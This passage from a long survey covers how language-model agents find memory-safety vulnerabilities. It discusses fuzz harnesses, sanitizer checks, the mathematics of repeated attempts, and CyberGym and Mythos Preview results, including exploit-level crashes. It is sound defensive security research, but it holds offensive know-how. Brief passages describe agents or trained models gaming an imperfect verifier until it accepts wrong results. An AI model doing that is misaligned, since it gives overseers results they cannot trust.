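*Quality-Assured Fuzz Harness Generation via the Four Principles Framework* (Sheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which the QuartetFuzz system had to replace 100 human-written harnesses without seeing them. It produced 96 usable ones at an average cost of $1.65. The model-written harnesses matched the human-written ones on coverage, at least in short runs. Both reached an average of 17.7% of the lines of code in ten-minute runs without starting inputs.

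FuzzAgent, a system by Lyu and colleagues, also prepares the build, the dictionary and the starting inputs. On 20 libraries, it reached 45% more branches (outcomes of decisions in the code) than the OSS-Fuzz harnesses, at a model cost of $3.17 per library. Replacing its model, DeepSeek V3.2, with the newer GLM-5.2 raised coverage by another 18%.

### Crashes that belong to the harness

Coverage doesn't show whether a harness uses the library correctly. Lyu and colleagues describe a model-written harness for libaom, a video library, that uses one input byte to choose between two picture formats. The first format stores two colour layers at half the picture's width and height, so each layer of a 100 by 100 picture needs 2,500 bytes. The second stores them at full size, so each needs 10,000 bytes. The harness always allocates the smaller amount. When the input byte selects the larger format,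 the library reads past the end of the allocated memory, and ASan reports a heap buffer overflow several calls deep in libaom's own code.

ASan is right that the program made an illegal read, but the mistake is in the harness. A sanitizer that never raises a false alarm about memory can therefore still be part of a verifier that raises many false alarms about the library. Lyu and colleagues ran FuzzAgent and three earlier systems on the same libraries and checked by hand the crashes that each system had classified as library bugs:

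| System | Crashes classified as library bugs | Real library bugs | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptFuzz | 89 | 5 | 5.6% |
| PromeFuzz | 316 | 1 | 0.3% |
| ProteusFuzz | 439 | 4 | 0.9% |
| FuzzAgent | 128 | 102 | 79.7% |

FuzzAgent's advantage comes largely from inspecting the values of objects at the time of the crash and then finding the library's rules for those objects. The researchers measured the competing tools themselves, and their results may understate how well those tools perform. For PromeFuzz, Sheng and colleagues cite a precision of 89.7% from earlier work, which is so far from the researchers' measurement that precision must depend heavily on the libraries and the set-up. At either level of precision, someone has to sort the crashes. QuartetFuzz's 115 harnesses for 23 projects produced 81 sanitizer crashes, and its own triage attributed 44 to the harness and 37 to the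 library.

The team reported the 37 to maintainers, along with five more that it found using better starting inputs, for a total of 42 reports. Maintainers rejected two, which Sheng and colleagues give as a false-positive rate of 4.8%. Eleven reports were still waiting for an answer, so the rate among those decided was 2 in 31, or 6.5%. Maintainers remember earlier tools that produced a higher share of false reports. When the team offered AI-written harnesses and bug reports to 50 OSS-Fuzz projects, 58% never replied and 10% refused. The main worry was false reports.

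People make the same mistakes, though less often. Sheng and colleagues audited 586 harnesses that OSS-Fuzz was already running and found 53 defects, 45 of which maintainers had confirmed. Fourteen caused false crashes, or about one for every 42 harnesses, which is roughly in line with the "near-zero false positive rate" that Kilian and Ingram claim for the service. Developers had reviewed these harnesses and run them for years, whereas a new model-written harness has no such history.

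A bad harness can also hide bugs. One of the audited OpenSSL harnesses called the library's functions in the wrong order. After the researchers corrected it, ASan caught a read past the end of a buffer in encryption code, a bug that had been there for over 25 years. Even a correct harness may test too little. Lyu and colleagues describe a harness for the compression library zlib that calls the main compression function but never sets the optional file header, so the code that handles the header can't run, whatever bytes the fuzzer tries.

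### Testing whether a situation can arise

The same difficulty appears when a tool tests a function on its own. *Agentic Model Checking* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes BMC-Agent, which combines language models with a *bounded model checker*, a program that treats a function's inputs as unknowns and searches for values that would cause a forbidden operation within a limited number of steps. In one example, a small function reads four bytes from the address in a pointer. The checker quickly finds that the read is illegal if the pointer leads to fewer than four bytes. But every caller in the program checks the length first, so the illegal read never happens.

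The system puts such findings through four stages. Each removes one kind of impossible situation and leaves others:

| Stage | What it tests | What may still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Callee feasibility | Whether the error remains when the real code replaces simplified stand-ins for the functions that the suspect function calls | No caller may be able to supply the inputs |
| Input reachability | Whether each caller, going up the chain, could pass on the values that cause the error | Each step may be possible alone, but not all of them in one run |
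| Dynamic replay | Whether a compiled program that starts at the top of the chain really fails | The program may make calls that the real system would never make |
| Realism audit | Whether the situation could arise in a deployed system, or needs, for example, an impossible hardware state | The judgement comes partly from a language model |

The four-byte reader fails at the second stage. BMC-Agent then adds "needs four readable bytes" to its description of the function and checks that every caller meets the requirement. If the library makes the function public, an outside program could still call it with a shorter block. Whether that would be a bug in the library depends on what the library guarantees its users, and that can't be determined by running the code.

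Sun and colleagues applied the system to 600 functions of VibeOS, a small operating system written largely by AI. The checker produced 3,670 counterexamples, which the system merged into 785 groups. It sent 161 cases to the realism audit and, after all four stages, reported 43 candidates. The researchers then read the source code and confirmed 21 of them. In a smaller test on 47 functions, removing the replay stage reduced the number of confirmed bugs from 11 to 7. Without the realism audit, the number fell to 1, because the system uses the audit to correct its assumptions as well as to discard bad reports.

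### Software that doesn't fit in a harness

Lyu and colleagues spent 8 to 12 hours of manual work preparing a new library for three of the older model-based systems, and about 5 hours for Google's own generator. They also cite a survey of 968,922 OSS-Fuzz builds, of which 91,240, or 9%, had failed. FuzzAgent needed no manual work on its 20 libraries, but a library that takes a block of data and returns a result suits a harness unusually well.

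Other software conflicts with LLVM's rules for a good harness. A device driver waits for responses from hardware, so the harness has to imitate the device, and a poor imitation causes crashes that no real device would. For a program that communicates over a network, the harness has to supply the other side of the exchange. Team Atlanta points out that fuzzing TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic, requires a generator of valid opening messages, and that one missing detail keeps the fuzzer from getting past the parser. Long-lived state is even harder to handle, because if a use-after-free appears only after an hour of traffic, each attempt takes an hour. A fast harness might make a thousand attempts per second, or 3.6 million in that hour.

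The bugs in such software may be ordinary memory errors that ASan or its kernel version would detect immediately, but it is difficult to create the conditions for the check. Testing the OpenBSD flaw described earlier requires a running copy of the operating system, a way to send it the unusual packet, and a restart each time the test succeeds. BMC-Agent's replay stage runs on an ordinary computer rather than the target hardware, and Sun and colleagues acknowledge that it may therefore miss real bugs. They still found 32 defects in U-Boot, which starts the operating system on many small devices. An attacker can reach several of these only by preparing a removable drive for U-Boot to read, and nobody has yet written a fuzzing harness for that case.

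## Why a cheap, reliable check lets more attempts replace more skill

A fuzzer works almost blindly. It succeeds because it can make millions of attempts and a program recognises the few that work. A language model makes far fewer and far better attempts, but the same reasoning applies to it. The argument has six premises:

1. Each attempt has some chance of finding the bug, however small.
2. The attempts differ from one another.
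3. Checking the result of an attempt is cheap.
4. The check rarely accepts a wrong result.
5. A failed attempt costs only the computing it used.
6. A bug, once confirmed, stays found.

If all six hold, even a model that learns nothing between attempts can, with enough of them, find a bug it would almost never find in one. Someone with a mediocre model can then make up for its lack of skill by paying for more attempts.

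If one attempt succeeds with probability *p*, it fails with probability 1 − *p*. If the attempts are independent, all *k* of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ, so

P(at least one success in *k* attempts) = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

If each attempt has a probability *p* = 0.001 of success, the chance of at least one success is about 63% after 1,000 attempts and about 95% after 3,000. For any small *p*, reaching a 95% chance takes roughly 3/*p* attempts. A model with half the chance per attempt needs twice as many attempts, so it is cheaper overall if each attempt costs less than half as much.

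Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, tested whether more attempts could make up for less skill on SWE-bench Lite, a set of real problems from open-source projects, where a project's own tests can check a proposed repair. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, a cheap model, solved 15.9% of the problems in one attempt and 56% in 250. The best system of the time solved 43% in one attempt. Five attempts per problem with the cheap model solved 29.6% for $10.80 in total, while one attempt with GPT-4o solved 24.0% for $39. A problem counted as solved if any attempt passed the tests, so these figures overstate the gains if the tests accept wrong repairs.

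A search for a vulnerability in Linux gives an idea of how small *p* can be. Heelan (2025), in *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899*, describes running OpenAI's o3 model 100 times on part of ksmbd, the file-sharing server in the Linux kernel. The code contained a use-after-free that Heelan had already found by hand. The last column below applies the formula to the measured success rates:

| Model | Lines of code supplied | Runs that found the flaw | Runs needed for a 95% chance |
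|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | about 3,300 | 8 of 100 | 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | about 3,300 | 3 of 100 | 99 |
| o3 | about 12,000 | 1 of 100 | 299 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | about 3,300 | 0 of 100 | unknown |

These estimates are rough because the counts are small. Even the model that never found the flaw could have almost a 3% chance of finding it per run, since a model with that chance would fail all 100 runs about 5% of the time.

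While reading the output from the 12,000-line runs, Heelan noticed a report of a similar flaw in the code that logs a user off. Repeated runs had found a real, previously unknown vulnerability in the Linux kernel. But Heelan had no automatic check, so he had to pick that report out from the false ones, and he puts the ratio of real to false reports at about 1 to 50. In a comment below the post, he writes that with some way to verify solutions "it doesn't matter if the LLM generates 99% nonsense", because a program can filter it out.

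### What the check contributes

Suppose a model has written 500 bug reports, of which 10 are true, and an engineer needs an hour to judge each one. One check passes 90% of the true reports and 10% of the false ones. A stricter check also passes 90% of the true reports, but only 0.1% of the false ones.

| Check | True reports left | False reports left | Precision | Hours of review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
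| None | 10 | 490 | 2% | 500 |
| Passes 10% of false reports | 9 | 49 | 16% | 58 |
| Passes 0.1% of false reports | 9 | 0.5 on average | 95% | 9 or 10 |

The weaker check saves 442 hours, but five out of six reports that pass it are false. The stricter check usually leaves no false reports, and the engineer finishes in just over a day.

The reason is easier to see in odds. A check changes the odds that a report is true as follows:

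odds after = odds before × (share of true reports passed / share of false reports passed)

The odds that a report is true start at 10 to 490. The weaker check multiplies them by 0.9/0.1, or 9, and the stricter one by 0.9/0.001, or 900. If the weaker check passed every true report instead of 90% of them, its multiplier would rise only from 9 to 10. When most reports are wrong, a check's usefulness depends almost entirely on how rarely it accepts a wrong one.

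Wrongly rejected reports also do less damage because more attempts can make up for them. If a check misses half of the true finds at random, the chance of a confirmed find per attempt falls from *p* to *p*/2, and twice as many attempts make up the difference. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) make this point in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, but add that more attempts wouldn't help if a verifier rejected every correct solution to a problem. They were unsure whether this happens in practice. It does with sanitizers, since ASan misses an overflow that stays inside a single record no matter how many attempts trigger it.

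### Filtering results and guiding the search

So far the check has served as a filter that accepts or rejects each finished attempt, and the next attempt starts from scratch. An agent can also use the check for feedback by running it during an attempt, reading the result and correcting its input. Good feedback raises *p*, which filtering leaves unchanged.

Coverage gave the fuzzer in the "HI!" example this kind of help by showing when it had one more letter right. An agent benefits similarly if it can see after each run which of the required conditions its input met.

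Anthropic calls a check that an agent can use like this a "task verifier" and reports that they helped Claude Opus 4.6 find bugs in Firefox. The company also uses them for repairs. One tool tests whether the original input still triggers the bug after a proposed fix, and another runs the project's tests to check that the fix hasn't broken anything else.

Some systems separate guiding the search from checking its results. DrillAgent, by Li and colleagues, compiles the software twice. One copy records which code runs, and the agent uses that record to work towards the suspected flaw. The other contains a sanitizer, which detects whether the input triggers an error. DrillAgent counts a success only if the type and location of the error match the known vulnerability, because a crash elsewhere would prove a different bug.

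Desai and colleagues tested their feedback system on 203 known vulnerabilities. With DeepSeek 3.1, one of the weakest models at this task, it produced working proofs of concept for 42% of them. Agents using GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4 produced fewer, even though they received a written description of each flaw and a record of the function calls leading to the crash. With the newer DeepSeek 3.2, the system's figure rose to 64.6%. The system also gave its model an analysis of the source code, so feedback accounts for only part of the advantage. Still, the result fits the argument that better tools can make up for a good deal of a model's lack of skill.

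Brown and colleagues used their verifiers only as filters. They expected feedback to improve the results but noted that it makes each attempt longer and more expensive. An agent that sees every verdict can also keep changing its input until the check accepts it, possibly because of a fault in the check. Stroebl and colleagues raise the same concern about training, where a model rewarded by an imperfect verifier may learn to exploit the verifier's weaknesses. One precaution is to repeat the final test in a clean environment the agent has never touched. Anthropic's researchers did this with the first Firefox bug, using a separate virtual machine and the latest release of the browser.

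### What a failed attempt costs

If every attempt produces something to check, the average cost of a find is

(cost of an attempt + cost of a check) / *p*

A cheap check matters most when the model is least likely to be right. If each attempt costs $1 and succeeds with probability *p* = 0.001, an automatic check at one cent per attempt brings the average cost of a find to $1,010. An engineer's check at $50 per attempt would bring it to $51,000, nearly all of it spent on reading failed attempts. At *p* = 0.5, the engineer's checks would add only $100 per find.

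In the Firefox work, Claude found crashes faster than people could validate them. It took twenty minutes to report its first bug, a use-after-free in Firefox's JavaScript engine. Three people at Anthropic validated the bug, and by the time they had submitted it, Claude had produced fifty more inputs that crashed the browser. Mozilla then encouraged them to send everything in bulk without validating each case by hand. Mozilla was unusually well prepared for this, and later built its own AI search on top of its existing fuzzing infrastructure. A project without such infrastructure has to set up the check before it can benefit from the attempts.

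Failed attempts do little harm as long as the search runs on a private copy of the software. Carlini and colleagues start each agent in a container, an isolated environment that holds the program and its source code and has no internet connection. A failed attempt there alerts nobody and breaks nothing that matters, unlike a failed attack on a live system. The cost of a find should still include the failed runs, because nobody can tell in advance which run will succeed. Carlini and colleagues make this point about OpenBSD, where the run that found the worst flaw cost under $50 but was one of a thousand that together cost just under $20,000.

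Later failures also do not undo a confirmed find. The PoC is a file that anyone can run again, so the total number of bugs found can only grow. A success rate of one in a thousand can therefore be enough for a search, though most work requires a higher rate. An accounts department, for example, needs nearly every payroll to be right. Once maintainers have repaired the bugs that a model finds easily, however, the next search of the same program starts with a lower *p*.

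### Bugs that stay out of reach

If *p* is zero, 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ is zero for every *k*. Brown and colleagues found something close to this on CodeContests, a set of programming-competition problems. Gemma-2B, a small Google model, solved 0.02% of them in one attempt and 7.1% in 10,000. The eight models in the Pythia family solved none in 10,000 attempts, perhaps because their training data contained less code. In principle, a model that gives every possible text some probability would eventually write the right program, but a chance of one in a trillion might as well be zero when the number of attempts is limited.

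Real programs contain many bugs, each with its own *p*, and this makes progress much slower than the formula for a single bug suggests. Imagine a set of bugs for which *p* is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The share still unfound after *k* attempts on each is the average of (1 − *p*)ᵏ over all values of *p*:

∫₀¹ (1 − *p*)ᵏ d*p* = 1/(*k* + 1)

Nine attempts leave 10% of the bugs unfound, 99 attempts leave 1%, and 999 leave 0.1%. Each tenfold reduction takes about ten times as many attempts. But for a single bug with *p* = 0.5, ten attempts already reduce the chance of missing it to 0.1%. The easy bugs are found early, so almost all the bugs left for later attempts have a very small *p*.

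Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, used this idea to explain why the average failure rate over a set of problems in the earlier results fell only as a power law, roughly as *ak*⁻ᵇ for constants *a* and *b*. The failure rate for each problem should fall exponentially with the number of attempts. They found that it did for each of 128 mathematics problems and 159 attempts to make chatbots answer harmful requests. They also proved that, under mild conditions, the power law appears exactly when the density of problems near *p* = 0 is proportional to *p*ᵇ⁻¹. In the evenly spread example the density is constant, so *b* is 1. A smaller *b* means more very hard problems and slower progress.

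Whoever runs a search can use this result to estimate the spread of *p* from a modest number of attempts and then predict what many more would yield. In tests on artificial data, Schaeffer and colleagues needed 100 to 10,000 times less computing for this than the usual method of extending the curve. However, bugs that no run has found yet allow only a guess about the low end of the spread, which is often the interesting part in security.

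Sometimes further attempts stop producing new successes. *Patch-to-PoC* (2026) tested an AI agent on 100 known vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, and the agent reproduced 56 of them in one run and 52 in another. If every vulnerability had had the same chance of being reproduced, the two runs together should have covered about 79, but they covered 63. A third run on the remaining 37 added one more, and further runs added none. Evidently, the agent could reproduce some of the vulnerabilities, mostly on the first try, and could not reproduce the others at all.

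### Attempts that repeat one another

Two runs with the same instructions are independent in that luck in one doesn't affect the other. But they come from the same model, which finds the same bugs easy and has the same blind spots each time. Their results are therefore correlated, and overlap much more than those of two unrelated searchers would. *MobileCybench* (2026), a benchmark for finding flaws in mobile apps, tested each combination of agent, app and attack conditions twice. Both attempts succeeded in 47 combinations, and they almost always triggered the same vulnerability, so the second success usually added no new bug.

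How much a repeat run adds varies widely between models and tasks. *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (2026) ran several models twice each and counted only vulnerabilities that had passed a review. The share of a model's finds that appeared in both runs ranged from 35% to 83%, so a second run was well worth doing for the least consistent model.

Each additional run adds fewer new findings. *The History Is the Detector* (2026) reports that ten identical scans with GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, produced 243 different findings in total. A typical scan produced about 134 of these, a second added 32 on average, and a third added 18. Only 56 findings appeared in all ten scans, and 55 appeared in just one. Some of those 55 may be rare discoveries and others mistakes, and repeating the scan isn't enough to tell which are which.

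Changing the model helps more than repeating it, at least a little. Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues (2026), in *HoF-Bench*, took 95 publicly registered vulnerabilities that the AI system of their company, AISLE, had discovered and tested whether ten inexpensive models could find them again. Each model read the relevant files four times, and a larger model that knew the answers judged the reports. One pass found 68% of what four passes of the same model found. The figures for the best combinations were close:

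| Passes | Vulnerabilities found, of 95 | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 4 by the best model, GPT-5.6 luna | 65 | $128 |
| 1 by each of the four best models | 68 on average | not given |
| 12 divided among three inexpensive models | 70 | $66 |

A lead of three to five vulnerabilities is small for a set of 95, but the setup in the last row also cost about half as much as the one in the first. All ten models together, with four passes each and a short summary of the code, still missed 11 vulnerabilities, nine of them in C programs. Different models also miss some of the same vulnerabilities, and here the ones they all missed were mostly in the kind of software for which sanitizers exist.

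Another way to make attempts differ is to give each agent a different file, as Carlini and colleagues do so that hundreds of agents don't all report the same bug. First they have the model rate each file from 1 to 5 for how likely it is to contain an interesting bug. A file that only defines constants gets a 1, and one that reads raw data from the internet gets a 5. The agents then start with the highest-rated files. In the Firefox work, Claude went through nearly 6,000 C++ files.

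Dividing up the code may also raise *p*. In Heelan's experiment, o3 found the known flaw in 8% of runs when it received only the code around one command, and in 1% when it received the code for all the commands. At those rates, a 95% chance of finding the flaw takes 36 narrow runs or 299 broad ones. Someone who did not know which command was at fault could therefore search eight commands separately in fewer runs than one broad search, with about a quarter as much text in each run. The estimate is shaky because the 1% comes from a single success. A narrow search can also miss a flaw that depends on several distant pieces of code. In the collection by Simecek and colleagues, 31 of the 95 vulnerabilities involved more than one file.

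### When the check accepts wrong answers

More attempts also give wrong answers more chances to slip through. Let *t* be the probability that the check accepts a right result, and *f* the probability that it accepts a wrong one. If a model keeps trying until the check accepts something, the accepted result is right with probability

*pt* / (*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

The number of attempts doesn't appear in this expression, so a bigger budget can't improve it. With *p* = 0.001 and *t* = 0.9, the accepted answer is right less than 1% of the time if the check accepts 10% of wrong results, and 47% of the time if it accepts 0.1%. To reach 99%, *f* has to be about one in 110,000. The check has to accept wrong results far less often than the model produces right ones. This requirement is strictest for the hard bugs that justify thousands of attempts, because *p* is smallest for them.

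Stroebl and colleagues tested whether repeated attempts can replace skill when the verifier is imperfect, in a paper first titled *Inference Scaling fLaws*. Models wrote short programs until one passed a small set of tests, which served as the verifier. The researchers then ran a much larger set of tests on the programs that had passed. Weaker models produced more programs that passed the small set but failed the large one. Some did so often enough that GPT-4o was right more often with a single attempt than they were with unlimited attempts, so repetition with that verifier could not make up for their lack of skill.

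They also calculated the best limit on the number of attempts. If accepting a wrong program does four times as much harm as accepting a right one does good, the best limit was five or fewer for all four models they examined, even with free computing. If wrong programs are harmful enough, the best limit is zero. The share of wrong programs among accepted ones rises with the number of attempts, because the models solve the easy tasks right away and later attempts all go to hard tasks, where a faulty program is more likely to be the first to pass. The rise was steep for some models and gentle for others, and they found no clear reason for the difference.

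A vulnerability search has a similar problem, even though it doesn't have to stop at the first accepted result. Suppose the search that produced 500 reports runs ten times as long and produces 5,000, of which 100 are true. Many of the true reports describe the same bugs, so the number of different bugs rises only from 10 to, say, 12. The false reports rise to 4,900. If they are all different, the check that passes a tenth of them leaves 490 to read, up from 49, for two more bugs, while the stricter check leaves about five.

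*Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026), a test by the security company Snyk, suggests that false reports repeat less often than correct ones. Several models each examined the same JavaScript code five times. Of the known flaws that a model found at all, it found 85% in every run. Of the 161 reports that matched no known flaw, half appeared only once and 14% appeared every time. The list of known flaws came from Snyk's own scanner, so some unmatched reports may be real flaws that the scanner missed. If most of the unmatched reports are false, repeating these scans would have added mainly false reports.

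This limit does not apply to proof checkers, which test every step of a formal mathematical proof, because they accept no wrong proofs. ASan is almost as reliable when the harness is correct. All 112 Firefox reports proved real, which is good evidence of this, although 112 successes in a row would not be surprising even if 2% of such reports were false.

Repeating a check helps against errors that vary from run to run. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of the problems in SWE-bench Lite had tests that gave different results for the same program on different runs. If such a test wrongly passes a program one time in ten, and the errors are independent, three runs in a row will all be wrong only once in 1,000. But a harness that always allocates too little memory will produce the same false crash however many times it is rerun.

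### Searching without a check

Agreement between runs can replace a verifier only for bugs that the model finds easily. Keeping whatever most runs report filters out false findings if they don't recur, but it also discards the rare bugs, which are the reason for making so many attempts. Brown and colleagues saw this in mathematics problems that had no automatic verifier. As Llama-3-8B-Instruct went from 100 to 10,000 attempts per problem, the share of problems with at least one right answer rose from 82.9% to 98.4%. They tried picking the most common answer, and also picking the answer that another model scored highest. Their best method chose the right answer for 40.5% of problems at 100 attempts and 41.4% at 10,000, so most of the additional right answers went unrecognised.

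Later work has studied imperfect checks. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) notes that most theory had assumed an accurate verifier, and works out how the verifier's errors and the model's range of answers together determine how far a search falls short of the best possible result. In *Test-Time Self-Play* (2026), Yoshiyama, Ashirmatov and colleagues ran an experiment on programming problems, using real test suites and verifiers that rejected 0%, 25%, 50% or 75% of wrong solutions. Extra attempts by the original model helped mainly when the verifier was strong.

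Their own method needs no verifier for the original problem. One copy of a model invents related practice problems, each with a program that supplies the answers, and another copy trains on them. This raised the average share of correct solutions by 35 percentage points, but the gain was close to zero on problems that the model had solved in 10% of attempts or fewer. Plain repeated attempts with the strongest verifiers did slightly better on those problems, because the verifiers could pick out the rare correct solutions. Both of o3's success rates on Heelan's known flaw, 8% and 1%, were also below 10%.

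## What AI systems have found with a sanitizer as judge

In 2024, Project Zero, a Google team that looks for vulnerabilities in widely used software, began giving language models a bug hunter's tools, such as a debugger and a way to look up code. Its first system, Naptime, led to Big Sleep, an agent that the team built with Google DeepMind. Late that year, Big Sleep found a memory bug in SQLite, a database used in most phones and browsers, before the faulty code reached an official release. According to Google, it later found bugs in the Chrome browser's graphics code and in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. *Revelio* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls Naptime and Big Sleep pioneers in having a sanitizer check an agent's guesses.

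DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge used the same kind of check. Seven teams competed in the final, which ended in August 2025. Their systems found 54 vulnerabilities that the organisers had planted in real open-source programs and repaired 43 of them, at an average cost of about $152 per task. They also found 18 that the organisers had not planted. Team Atlanta won, and Trail of Bits came second.

Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used sanitizers both to build the benchmark *SEC-bench* and to score agents on it. They started with 38,201 published vulnerabilities and kept the 898 that had enough documentation and a sanitizer report. Agents then tried to compile each program, reproduce the crash and patch the program so that the crash no longer occurred. The agents completed all three steps for 200 vulnerabilities, at an average cost of 87 cents each. When other agents had to write PoCs for these 200,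 the best succeeded on 18%, even though it received a description of each flaw and the sanitizer's report.

### Reproducing known crashes

*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger test of the same ability, with 1,507 vulnerabilities that OSS-Fuzz had found in 188 projects. For each one, an agent receives the source code from just before the repair, a short description of the flaw and a compiled copy of the program to test inputs on, and must produce an input that triggers the flaw. Wang and colleagues cite an estimate that a human expert needs about five hours to reproduce a vulnerability from a public report.

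A crash alone wouldn't prove that the agent had triggered the right flaw, because an old version of a C program usually contains several. CyberGym therefore runs the input on two versions of the program, both built with sanitizers:

| Version before the repair | Version after the repair | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Sanitizer error | No error | Success, since the repair removed what the input triggered |
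| Sanitizer error | Sanitizer error | Failure |
| No error | Either result | Failure |

Some of the results in the second row are good work. An input can crash both versions because the repair was incomplete or because the agent found a different bug. Wang and colleagues examined such inputs and found 17 incomplete repairs and 10 previously unreported vulnerabilities. CyberGym counts all these inputs as failures because its scoring has to test something narrower than whether an input causes a memory error.

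In the first evaluation, in 2025, the best agents succeeded about 20% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 17.9%, and GPT-5 scored 22.0% with extended reasoning and 7.7% without it. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview had scored 83.1% and Claude Opus 4.6 66.6%, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. Security companies and universities then took the lead with systems that direct one or more models through many steps. *复旦“白泽”跻身CyberGym榜单全球第二* (江, 2026) reported in mid-August that the Chinese company Sangfor was first and Fudan University second. Two weeks later the security company TrendAI was ahead, according to *TrendAI ranks first on CyberGym Agentic AI Security Benchmark* (Gibson, 2026). The highest score reported by mid-September was 98.5%, from the Chinese technology company Ant Group, according to 钛媒体's *蚂蚁集团AI安全实验室登顶CyberGym榜单，漏洞验证成功率98.5%*.

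| Reported | Model or system | Success on CyberGym |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Best agents in the first evaluation | about 20% |
| April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 66.6% |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 83.1% |
| August 2026 | Fudan University's Whitzard | 91.2% |
| August 2026 | Sangfor | 93.1% |
| August 2026 | TrendAI's AESIR | 97% |
| September 2026 | Ant Group's Tiangong | 98.5% |

The tasks and the check stayed the same, so the rise is due to the models and the software that directs them. The software accounts for a good part of it. Fudan's system used only DeepSeek-V4-Flash, an inexpensive model, and 江 reports a 14.5% improvement over DeepSeek's own published result. All 1,507 tasks cost less than 5,000 yuan, or at most about 3.3 yuan (roughly half a US dollar) per task.

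CyberGym can measure little further progress, because a score of 98.5% leaves only about 23 tasks unsolved, and some of those may be faulty. Wang and colleagues used a language model to filter out tasks with poor descriptions. People then checked a sample of 300 tasks and found that 96% of the accepted descriptions were good enough. If the same share holds for the whole set, about 60 tasks have a poor description.

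High scores are also weaker evidence of search ability than they seem. The description tells the agent roughly where the flaw is and what causes it, while someone looking for new bugs has no such help. The flaws also became public between 2017 and April 2025, so a recent model's training data may include some of them. Wang and colleagues also ran agents on 431 projects without any description, and the agents found 25 previously unknown vulnerabilities, which the models can't have memorised because nobody had reported them.

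### The same check with a stronger model

Carlini and colleagues moved to unreported bugs for this reason. Each agent worked on its own file, with a paragraph of instructions that essentially asked it to find a vulnerability. It read the code, ran the program to test its suspicions, and either reported that it had found nothing or wrote a report with a PoC. A final agent then read each report and judged whether the bug was real and interesting, to remove bugs that would affect almost nobody.

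The thousand runs on OpenBSD cost just under $20,000 and produced several dozen findings besides the network crash. If that means around forty, each finding cost about $500. The crash had gone unnoticed for 27 years, probably because it requires a number in the incoming packet to be both below one limit and above a higher one, which looks impossible. But OpenBSD's method of comparing these numbers fails when they are very far apart, so both can be true. A person reading the code could easily dismiss this case, but running a PoC settles it because the machine either crashes or keeps running.

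Several hundred runs on FFmpeg cost about $10,000. Besides the flaw in the slice table, the runs found bugs in the code for H.264 and two other video formats. FFmpeg's developers had fixed three of the new vulnerabilities by the time Carlini and colleagues published. Mythos Preview also found a memory bug in a virtual machine monitor, a program that keeps a cloud service's customers isolated from one another. The monitor's developers had written it in a memory-safe language, but such languages let programmers turn off the protection in marked sections of code, and the bug was in one of those sections.

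The older Opus 4.6 produced the 112 Firefox reports, all of which were confirmed, so reports checked with a sanitizer were already highly reliable before Mythos Preview. The newer model differed mainly in how many bugs it found and what it could do with them.

Anthropic's benchmark of about 7,000 entry points from OSS-Fuzz comes closest to isolating the effect of the model. Each model gets one run per entry point, and Anthropic grades the worst crash it produced on a scale from 1 (a basic crash) to 5 (a complete "control flow hijack", where the input determines which instructions the program runs next).

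| Worst crash reached | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Steps 1 and 2 | about 250 to 275 | 595 |
| Steps 3 and 4 | 1 | a handful |
| Step 5 | 0 | 10 |

Sonnet 4.6, a cheaper model, did about as well as Opus 4.6. The harnesses and the number of attempts stayed the same, so Mythos Preview's lead must come from a higher chance of success per attempt, the *p* in the earlier formula. Mythos Preview caused roughly twice as many basic crashes, but the difference at the top of the scale is more striking. A sanitizer can confirm the basic crashes by itself. Step 5 requires evidence that the input controls the program, so the comparison there also depends on how Anthropic graded the results.

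*Myths in R2Land* (2026) describes how pancake, who maintains the program-analysis tool radare2 largely alone, fuzzed its code for years with ASan and Valgrind. Early in 2026, pancake also fixed all the bugs that OpenAI's security service Daybreak had found. In the autumn, Anthropic's OSS Scanner sent 372 more reports, each with an ASan log and a way to reproduce the crash, and pancake found no false positives among them. ASan had been available all along, but pancake had lacked inputs that would trigger these bugs. The paper gives much of the credit to the software around the scanner's model, which builds the program with ASan and checks the findings, and to the instructions that another model had helped write.

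Firefox offers a larger but less controlled comparison. According to Anthropic, Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6. Mozilla had also built its own search system by then, so it's hard to say how much of the increase came from the model. In *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Ho reviewed the public evidence and found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend. The practical gain in finding flaws was less clear. This fits the benchmark, where the sharpest difference was at the top of the scale.

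### Other reasons for choosing memory bugs

The large number of memory bugs in these results does not prove that the verifier caused the success. Carlini and colleagues give four reasons for concentrating on memory bugs, roughly in order of importance. First, critical software, such as operating systems and browsers, is written in C and C++. Second, people have examined this code so often that the remaining bugs are difficult, which makes them a good test of a model. Third, memory bugs are easy to check. Fourth, they already had long experience with such bugs and could validate the findings more efficiently.

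CyberGym has a similar history. Wang and colleagues chose memory bugs because they make up more than 70% of high-severity vulnerabilities in reports from Google, Microsoft and Mozilla, because OSS-Fuzz had left a large stock of old cases, and because reliable sanitizers were available. A count of what AI systems have found therefore reflects where researchers chose to look, as well as how easily a program could check the results. The experts' knowledge may also have helped, since someone who knows memory bugs well can build a better search and notice sooner when it goes wrong.

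A fairer test would keep the bug type fixed and vary how the system uses the check. Hou and colleagues did something close to this.

### Guessing cheaply and confirming strictly

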